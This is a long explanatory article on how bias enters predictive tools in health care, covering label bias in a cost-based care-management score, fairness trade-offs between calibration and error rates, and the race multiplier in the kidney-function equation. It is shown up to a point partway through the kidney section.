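# Engineered inequities: how bias and stereotypes get built into technologies and reinforced over time, with cases from health care

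## How bias gets into a predictive tool

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a tool's errors or decisions affect different groups of people, when the tool's purpose doesn't justify the difference. The tools are mostly predictive software, which estimates how likely a patient is to be ill or a borrower is to default. Hospitals and banks then act on the estimate.

In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued that designers can build discrimination into a technology without malice. She argued that automation can hide, speed up and worsen older discrimination while appearing neutral compared with the open racism of earlier decades. She uses the term "engineered inequity" for inequality that results from a technology's design, whatever its designers intended. One of her examples is Beauty AI, a 2016 online beauty contest in which software trained on pre-labeled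 photographs picked 44 winners from more than 6,000 entries. All but six of the winners were White, and the organizers said the result dismayed them.

The linguist John McWhorter objected that machines cannot be racist because they have neither brains nor intentions. Benjamin answers with the example of an insurance adjuster who enters a credit score and follows the rules. The adjuster has no ill will toward anyone, but the score carries forward the effects of housing and economic policies by which the US government concentrated wealth in White hands. In *The New Jim Code?*, the reporter Rebecca Koenig (2019) describes another of Benjamin's comparisons: when a man is breaking into a car, nobody asks whether he feels like a thief.

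Race here is a social category. People pick out certain features of appearance and ancestry, attach importance to them, and treat them as natural divisions. Race still affects health because it affects where people live, what care they get and what doctors record about them.

Benjamin's argument is a good reason to judge tools by their results, but it gives a hospital little help in finding the fault. *From biased robots to race as technology*, a review in the journal *ephemera*, similarly argues that Benjamin's book could engage more deeply with how the technologies work. Understanding that requires following a tool through its construction.

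### Building a tool, step by step

An emergency department might use software to estimate each arriving patient's chance of a heart attack. The developers collect records of past patients, decide which facts to use, choose an outcome to predict, set a goal for the software to optimize and pick a score that triggers an alert. Staff then act on the alert or ignore it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), by two computer scientists at MIT, uses a similar example and sorts the ways such a project can go wrong by stage. The final version, from 2021, lists seven sources of harm.

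Bias can first enter through the records used to build the tool. If few of them describe women with heart attacks, the model (the formula the software derives from the data) will miss more heart attacks in women. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias, and it can happen even when sampling is careful. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, for example, even a perfect sample gives the model little data about them. Records from Boston may also be a poor representation of patients in Indianapolis. And if a hospital has data only on patients whom doctors thought sick enough to test, the data leaves out everyone they sent home untested.

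*Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) describes several of these gaps in AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish national project on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there. One study took its data from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be richer. The healthy volunteers were on average younger than the patients, so a model could learn to use signs of age as signs of disease. Such a pattern, which predicts the outcome in the training data but is not evidence of the condition, is called a shortcut. The team worked from interviews and limited metadata, so these are risks in the data, not measured errors in a finished tool.

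Bias can enter through the features, too, which are the pieces of information that the model receives about each person. The project's hearing-loss study used a standard list of occupations with no entry for homemakers. When the researchers added one, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men. A feature can also mean different things in different people. Doctors use the HbA1c blood test to diagnose and monitor diabetes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, cites evidence that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex. A single model that treats a given level the same way for everyone may suit no group well, even if the data include equal numbers from each. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias.

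The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and if it is biased, adding more data will not fix the problem. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker is building a model to rate job applicants from their résumés, and it rarely recommends women. He adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes. His label was the rating that human assessors had given each candidate, so if they marked women down, the new records contain the same bias.

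Those ratings were a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Medicine uses many proxies, such as a diagnosis for having a condition or a prescription for pain medication for being in pain. If clerks mislabel patients at random, the errors will mostly cancel out in a large enough dataset. But if doctors miss a disease more often in women, the errors are all in the same direction, and a model trained on those diagnoses will also miss it more often in women. This is called label bias. The error in the label differs between groups, so a model that predicts the label accurately is still unfair with respect to the real outcome. One much-discussed health-care score used cost as a proxy for illness, and Kadija Ferryman (2022) points out in *Framing Inequity in Health Technology* that more diverse data would not have fixed it.

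A predictive tool can repeat past bias even when its labels contain no errors. In the interview with Koenig, Benjamin gives the example of a school that has hired from three elite schools for fifty years and now looks for new teachers who resemble its best current ones. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias.

Then the developers set an objective, the quantity that the software minimizes or maximizes in training. This is usually an average error, which gives larger groups more weight. Suppose a model errs on 2% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 30% of patients in the remaining 5%. Its overall error rate is 3.4%, which looks respectable. Cutting the majority's error rate by one percentage point would improve that figure as much as cutting the minority's from 30% to 11%. Suresh and Guttag use the term learning bias for modeling choices that widen such gaps, and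 evaluation bias for tests that fail to reveal them. In two common test sets of face photographs, for instance, dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so software that did badly on them could still score well overall.

The model usually outputs a number, and someone has to set a threshold score that determines how a person is treated. A lower threshold for the heart-attack alert means more false alarms but fewer missed patients. Suresh and Guttag describe setting the threshold but don't name a bias specific to it, although using one threshold for everyone can miss a much larger share of the ill in one group than in another.

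Bias can also enter at the last stage, when people use the tool. Developers built some risk scores only to predict reoffending, but courts have used them to help set the length of sentences. Staff may also trust an alert too much, or believe it only when it confirms what they already thought. These are forms of deployment bias, and what staff do enters the records used to train the next model.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had drawn a coarser map in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), long before hospitals used most of this software. They sorted bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that are older than the system. Technical bias comes from limits and choices in the design. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers planned for. Set against the steps above, the two schemes line up roughly like this:

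| Step | How a group can lose out | Source of harm (2021 list) | Origin (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling people | Few or untypical records of the group | Representation | Pre-existing or technical |
| Measuring features | Missing categories; one number with several meanings | Measurement, aggregation | Pre-existing or technical |
| Choosing a label | Record less accurate for the group, or a copy of past decisions | Measurement, historical | Pre-existing |
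| Setting and testing the objective | Average error hides the group's errors | Learning, evaluation | Technical |
| Fixing a threshold | More of the group's ill members fall on the wrong side | None | Technical |
| Acting on the output | Staff use the tool on people or tasks it does not fit | Deployment | Emergent |

The two lists match only loosely, since a sample from a private hospital reflects both who can afford private care and which hospital the team chose. The more detailed list is more useful for fixing bias, because each remedy addresses one step and depends on the others being sound. Collecting more records, for example, depends on their labels being right.

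### Calibration and missed patients

Suppose a clinic tries a tool on two groups, A and B, each with 20 ill people. The tool fails to detect the illness in 4 of them in group A and 8 in group B. Its false-negative rate, the share of ill people it misses, is 20% in A and 40% in B, so an ill person in B is twice as likely to go home without treatment.

That looks like a clear case of bias against B. Yet the same tool may be perfectly calibrated, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Let the tool give just two scores, 80% and 5%, and let the clinic flag everybody who gets the higher one:

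| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 175 |
| Scored 80% (flagged) | 20, of whom 16 are ill | 15, of whom 12 are ill |
| Scored 5% (not flagged) | 80, of whom 4 are ill | 160, of whom 8 are ill |

In both groups, exactly 80% of the flagged people and 5% of the rest are ill, so a doctor can interpret either score without knowing which group the patient belongs to. The illness is more common in group A, where 20% of people have it, than in group B, where about 11% do.

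To miss only 4 ill people in B, as in A, the clinic would have to find 4 more among those with a score of 5%, which would take about 80 extra flags. Group B would then have 95 flagged people, 16 of them ill. A flag would mean a 17% chance of illness in B and an 80% chance in A.

No cleverer design removes the conflict altogether. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration in each group and also for balance: ill people should get the same average score in both groups, and so should well people. They proved that a score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the condition is equally common in both groups. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Write p for the share of a group who are ill, s₁ for the average score of its ill members and s₀ for the average score of its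 well members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, and therefore p·(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)·s₀.

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes that the problem starts with the first step, because calibration ties each group's average score to how common the condition is in that group's data.

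Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the equivalent for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If the people a tool labels high-risk are equally likely to have the predicted outcome in two groups, but the outcome is more common in one group, the tool's false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, is an example. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk far more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were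 correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, a calibrated score had to have unequal error rates.

If a condition is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect tool whose scores indicate the same risk in both groups will generally have different error rates for each group.

Later results are less bleak. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that for a score calibrated over the whole population, the suitably weighted violations of calibration and balance add up to the score's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the groups divide between ill and well. Halving the error therefore halves the total. Violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not prove that nobody is worse off. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic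 Fairness*, required calibration of the score but equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. Both can hold if the features are informative enough, and their method achieved this on the COMPAS data. However, the average risk of flagged people then differs between groups.

A hospital has to decide whether equal false-negative rates across groups or calibration matters more for the way it will use the tool. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false-negative rates may be the right requirement for a screening test that leads to a second look, but a score that a physician reads against a single threshold is unusable without calibration.

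All these calculations depend on the recorded label being correct. Suppose 10 more people in group B were ill, but doctors had failed to diagnose them and the tool had given them all the low score. The tool would then have missed 18 of the group's 30 ill people, or 60%. The clinic's records would be unchanged, so the score would still look perfectly calibrated.

### Accuracy, allocation and stereotype

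If a tool has a higher false-negative rate for one group than for another, it is less accurate for that group, at least on that kind of error. Critics also say that tools give some groups fewer resources or spread stereotypes about them, and discussions of bias often fail to separate these three claims. Suresh and Guttag, following Solon Barocas and colleagues, call withholding resources or opportunities from a group an allocative harm, and stigmatizing or stereotyping a group a representational harm.

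A predictive tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still favor one of them. For example, a hospital might offer places in a rehabilitation program to the patients most likely to finish it. The predictions could be equally accurate for rich and poor patients and most places still go to the rich, who can more easily get time off work. A tool can also be less accurate for a group and still bring it more care, which happens when the tool overestimates the group's risk and high scores lead to extra care.

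The harm done by stereotypes is harder to count. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when somebody searches for African American names. If a lender sees the advertisements and turns an applicant down, that is an allocative harm. Even if no lender sees them, they repeat a stereotype to everyone who does. Accurate results can also reinforce stereotypes. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts while reinforcing the idea that chief executives are men. Whether the search should return more women is a judgment about harm, and Suresh and Guttag would have the people affected help make it.

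## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their care. The programs are expensive, so places are limited, and health systems rely on commercial software to identify the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

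Outside researchers can rarely examine such a tool, because most companies keep the details private. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, could examine one because a large academic hospital gave them the scores a widely used product had assigned to its primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the product's input data, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White. All had insurance.

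At the hospital, the software automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who received background information on each patient and decided whether the program would help. The software did not use race as a feature.

### Sicker at the same score

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients.

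A count of conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a diabetes test, 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that these gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

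The count of conditions also depends on what doctors record. This probably makes the measured gap too small, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.9, although the Black patients were sicker.

### Accurate on cost, biased on health

The manufacturer had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs.

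The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs were $35,541 and $34,059. Because the score was close to calibrated on cost, an audit that compared its predictions only with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The same amount of illness led to different amounts of spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the researchers matched patients on the specific conditions, the gap was still $1,144.

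A simplified formula shows why accurate predictions of cost then had to be biased on health. Suppose a White patient with H chronic conditions costs a + b·H dollars a year on average, and a Black patient with the same number costs g dollars less. If a White and a Black patient have the same expected cost, then

a + b·H(White) = a + b·H(Black) − g, and therefore H(Black) − H(White) = g/b.

If each condition added $3,000 a year, a gap of $1,801 would mean that the Black patient had 0.6 more conditions than a White patient with the same score. Real costs do not rise by a fixed amount per condition, but as long as Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, a score that predicts cost perfectly will still rank them lower.

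The average Black patient in the sample cost more than the average White patient, $8,442 against $7,540, so the finding is not quite right when summarized, as it sometimes is, as "hospitals spend less on Black patients". Black patients averaged 58% more active conditions, 1.90 against 1.20, but only 12% more spending. Their average score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, so someone who compared only average scores might have concluded that the software favored Black patients.

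Leaving race out did not prevent this, because the other features, such as past costs and procedures, already reflected the difference in care.

### Why equally sick patients had different costs

Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest two broad causes.

One reason is poverty, which is more common among Black patients. Poor patients with insurance may still live far from a clinic, lack transportation, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. They may also know less about when to seek care.

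The other is race itself, through discrimination or the relationship between doctor and patient. In a trial in Oakland, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health care system less. Some trace this partly to the Tuskegee study, in which the US government left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for instance when judging their intelligence or pain tolerance.

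The hospital's data cannot show how much each cause contributed, but they do show that the two groups received different kinds of care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for dialysis and emergency visits. They averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for White patients. This pattern is consistent with many Black patients getting treatment late, although other explanations are possible.

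Anything that lowers a group's spending without lowering its illness will bias the label, so the cause of the spending gap makes little difference to the software. A new label can change who gets into the program, but it won't remove the barriers that kept people from care.

### Changing the label

To test how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalizations) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race. The table describes the patients whom each model put at or above the 97th percentile.

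| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. As expected, that group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but it accounted for almost the same share of avoidable spending (18.2%, compared with 18.7% for the group chosen by predicted cost). Avoidable spending matters because care management works mostly by preventing the medical crises that put people in the hospital, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money therefore had a good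 reason to consider predicting something other than total cost.

Total cost was still an understandable choice because saving money is one of the programs' aims and insurers already have the data. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), that cost sums up a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. Cost was also the industry's standard measure, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

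According to the paper's abstract, correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much larger figure comes from a simulation, not from any of the three models. The researchers took the patients whom the original software had placed above the 97th percentile, 17.7% of whom were Black. They then replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

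The simulation measures how far the score was from treating equally sick patients alike, but a hospital could not use it as a selection rule. It uses each patient's race and illness instead of predicting illness from earlier data. It also makes swaps in only one direction, so a very sick White patient just below the threshold is never selected. The 26.7% from the label experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label.

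### What doctors and the manufacturer changed

Doctors made the enrollment decisions for most of the patients the software flagged, so they could have corrected its mistakes, but they corrected few, if any. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from among those with similar scores. They conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but by their own test a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

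The doctors do not seem to have picked out the sicker patients either. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% under the random draw. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised this share to 6.4%, and 26.9% of the people enrolled would have been Black. The doctors did not fully control who enrolled, since administrative rules might have excluded some patients, such as those in nursing homes or with gaps in their insurance.

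The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their study. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients across the whole dataset had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The company and the researchers then kept the features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on the company's data, and the paper describes adding the improvements to a later version of the product as a goal.

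### Need and benefit

Even if the label measured illness accurately, the score might not identify the patients whom the program would help most. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. A patient's benefit is the difference between what happens with the program and what would have happened without it. No medical record contains both outcomes, so measuring the benefit takes an experiment.

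*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the country. A local organization, the Camden Coalition, had become famous for a program that sought out people with frequent hospital stays and complex medical and social problems. After patients left the hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, arranged and attended their medical appointments, and helped them apply for benefits. The researchers randomly assigned 800 patients to this program or to usual care. More than half of the patients were Black, and about 30% were Hispanic.

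Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the program and 61.7% of the others were back in the hospital. The program had no detectable effect on readmission, in the full sample or in any subgroup the researchers had specified in advance.

Hospital admissions among the program's patients were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Without that comparison, the program would have looked effective. People who have just had several hospital stays are often at an unusually bad point, and on average they then improve whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Hotspotters Project*, the 2025 protocol for a Dutch trial of a similar program, this effect has often made earlier studies of heavy users of care inconclusive.

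The Camden trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since its confidence interval runs from a 6-point fall in readmissions to a rise of almost 8 points. It measured hospital use and deaths, but not whether patients felt better or had their diabetes under control. The team also often fell behind its own schedule, and only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, a review of such programs, attributes these delays to patients' lack of stable housing or a telephone, their behavioral health problems and a shortage of appointments.

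In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions. Some of them worked for the Camden Coalition. Their result is also weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the trial randomized who was offered the program, not how much they took part. Patients with a phone and a stable home may find it easier both to participate and to stay out of the hospital.

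These results don't show that the program at Obermeyer's hospital failed, because the Camden Coalition chose its patients by their hospital stays and social problems, not by a cost score, and they were probably much worse off. But the trial does show that people can have great needs and still get little from a particular program. Finkelstein and colleagues note that in several other randomized trials, care after hospital discharge substantially reduced readmissions among patients with less complex problems. If that pattern is general, the patients who would benefit most may be neither the most expensive nor the sickest.

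This makes it harder to conclude from the 2019 study that every Black patient the score left out missed care that would have made them healthier. The study did not measure whether they would have benefited. Its main finding still stands, that the score was worse at identifying the patients with the greatest needs when they were Black, which is what the hospital was using it to do. Whether giving more places to sicker patients improves anyone's health depends on the program. A hospital with more suitable candidates than places could find out by choosing among them at random.

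### When extra information makes a score worse

Replacing the label requires a measure of illness, which a developer may not have. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, giving the model more information about each patient, as developers are often inclined to do, can make its predictions of the real outcome worse.

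Their main example is about crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share of them. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend in the future. Yet a model trained to predict arrests will give them the higher risk score if it has their address, because they are more likely to be arrested again.

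Suppose two patients each cost $10,000 last year, but one lives beside a hospital and the other lives an hour from the nearest clinic. The second patient was probably sicker, because her care cost as much even though she had less access to it. She will also probably cost less next year than an equally sick person who lives closer. A model that predicts cost may therefore lower her score because of her address, even though it suggests greater need.

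The general result compares two models trained on the same biased label. One uses a set of features X, and the other also uses an extra feature Z. Measured against the real outcome, the change in mean squared error from adding Z is

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C.

V is how much the larger model's predictions vary among people with the same X, so it measures how much difference Z makes to the scores. It cannot be negative. C is the average covariance between those predictions and the real outcome among people with the same X. It is positive if people whose scores go up because of Z tend to have worse outcomes.

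If the label is accurate, C equals V, and adding Z reduces the error by V. If the label is biased, C can be less than half of V, or even zero or negative, and adding Z then makes the model worse. The larger model still looks better when tested against the biased label, which may be the only outcome the developer can check.

Random errors do not cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, adding features does not make the predictions worse.

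Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel tested the idea in a 2023 preprint, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the hospital's records without exposing real patients. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 available features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which model better identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of them at every program size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

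So a developer with only cost data can reduce the bias by leaving out some of the model's inputs. But the experiment does not show which omission helped most. The larger model used race, which the commercial software did not, so some of the improvement may have come from removing race rather than past costs.

Calculating C also poses a practical problem because it requires data on the real outcome. The preprint suggests collecting such data for a small sample of people, which may be too small to train a model but still large enough to test which features to drop.

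### Cost-based scores since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped other manufacturers would follow the one they had worked with, but it is hard to tell how many did. In 2019, eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Nobody seems to have published a count of the care-management programs that still ranked patients by predicted cost in 2025 or 2026.

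In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the health policy organization KFF, Obermeyer and the host, Chip Kahn, discussed how far the industry had come since the study. KFF's summary emphasizes that an AI tool's usefulness and fairness depend on the context of its data, but it gives no figures on how many tools have changed.

The advice to developers has become more specific. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, international guidance from December 2024, recommends that people who publish health data point out labels with a high risk of bias, including proxies such as health care cost used in place of need.

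Developers can also test for the problem before they choose a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) describes a metric based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this metric when the researchers used total cost to identify high-risk patients, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used active chronic conditions instead.

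The US government still predicts spending to decide how much to pay private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for those over 65. Medicare pays the plans a set amount for each member, using a formula that predicts the member's cost from demographic characteristics and past diagnoses. The formula is based on the historical spending of people in traditional Medicare.

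Spending is a more natural label for a payment formula than for care management, because the payment is meant to cover the cost of care. But if a group has received too little care, the formula will treat its low spending as normal and pay plans less for its members. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, examine ways to make the formula fairer and conclude that changing the algorithm will not eliminate health disparities without other policies.

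## A race multiplier in the formula for kidney function

Unlike the care-management score, some medical formulas have openly used a patient's race. A race correction is a term in a clinical formula that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The best-known example was in the formula that US laboratories used to estimate kidney function. For about two decades, it raised Black patients' results by 16% or 21%. This made their kidneys appear healthier, so some of them waited longer for a transplant.

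### Estimating kidney function from creatinine

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute, in milliliters, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. To measure GFR directly, staff infuse a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iothalamate, and take timed blood and urine samples. This is slow and expensive, so doctors nearly always use an estimate, the eGFR.

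Estimates of kidney function usually rely on creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The kidneys filter creatinine out of the blood, so its level rises as they fail. But muscular people also make more creatinine, a high-protein diet can raise the level, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises it without changing filtration. Equations include age and sex because they partly predict how much creatinine a person makes.

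For a man whose creatinine level S is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the equation that a research group called CKD-EPI published in 2009 was

eGFR = 141 × (S/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if the man is Black.

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68 gets an eGFR of 18.0 without the race multiplier. If his record lists him as Black, the same blood sample gives 20.9.

### Where the multipliers came from

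The first widely used multiplier dates from 1999 and was based on data from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial, which tested low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control. The trial measured GFR directly in 1,628 people with kidney disease. Researchers fitted an equation to data from 1,070 of them and tested it on the other 558. Only 197 participants (12.1%) were African American, according to *Comparison of equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate*, a study of kidney screening in Africa. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, add that staff assigned each person's ethnicity by skin color, and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 other participants as White.

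Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR. Without a term for race, the equation would have underestimated Black participants' kidney function. The researchers added a multiplier of 1.18, which became 1.21 after laboratories standardized the creatinine test.

The 2009 equation was based on ten studies with 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. Measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex, which gave the multiplier of 1.159. The new dataset was larger, but it included the MDRD participants, and many of its Black participants came from a single trial of people with high blood pressure. Mohottige and colleagues point out that this trial had no participants with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and that nearly half of its participants earned less than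 $15,000 a year.

The MDRD researchers explained the difference by citing earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies relied on convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. There is better evidence. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a 2023 defense of the multiplier, cites a national survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% greater in Black than in White participants. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* reports that in a large US study of kidney patients, adding measures of body composition to the equation cut the race term from 20% to 3.3%. Adding only height and weight to the 2009 equation made little difference, but these are poor measures of muscle.

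Genes may also help explain why creatinine tends to be higher in people with African ancestry. Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025), in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, studied 18,979 Americans with mixed African and European ancestry and no recorded kidney disease. GATM helps the body make creatine, which muscle turns into creatinine. One variant near the gene appeared in 41% of copies of that stretch of DNA in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in Europeans, and people who carried it had higher creatinine. Adjusting for a score made from ten such variants removed the association between African ancestry and creatinine. The researchers took creatinine from medical records and had no direct GFR measurements, so they could not fully separate creatinine production from kidney function.

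Even if this explanation is right, it is a better argument for a genetic test than for a race multiplier. If 41% of the copies of a gene in a population are one variant, and people inherit their two copies independently, about 35% of people don't carry that variant (0.59 × 0.59). A multiplier for everyone recorded as Black treats those people as if they did.

The multiplier also did not help in two studies of Black populations in Africa. In 100 Black South Africans with kidney disease, the MDRD equation was less accurate with the race term than without it, and a study in rural Ghana found the term unnecessary. The South Africans weighed 69.5 kg on average, compared with 79.6 kg for the MDRD participants, so a difference in muscle could explain the South African result. The American researchers had found a real difference in creatinine in their samples, but they had much less reason to apply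 the multiplier to everyone whom a clerk or doctor might record as Black.

### From the laboratory report to the waiting list

The multiplier could affect a patient even if the doctor had never heard of it, because laboratories calculated eGFR automatically and clinical guidelines recommended an equation that included race. In HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), a kidney specialist explains that before 2021, laboratory reports typically gave two numbers, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. The doctor then read the number listed for the patient's group.

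Transplant hospitals used the same numbers. Candidates for a kidney in the United States gain priority the longer they wait. A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to gain waiting time once their GFR is 20 or lower. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, said in a Q&A for patients that it had not previously specified which formula hospitals had to use.

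The man with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 could therefore start gaining waiting time if he was White, but not if he was Black, because multiplying by 1.159 raised his result to 20.9, above the cutoff of 20. A Black patient's unadjusted eGFR had to fall to 17.3 to meet the cutoff, or to 16.5 with the older multiplier of 1.21. If a patient's eGFR declines by two points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months.

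*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick et al., 2021) compared estimated kidney function with direct measurements in Black patients with kidney disease. Among the patients closest to needing a transplant, those with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, the estimate was on average 3.1 points too high with the multiplier and 1.7 points too low without it.

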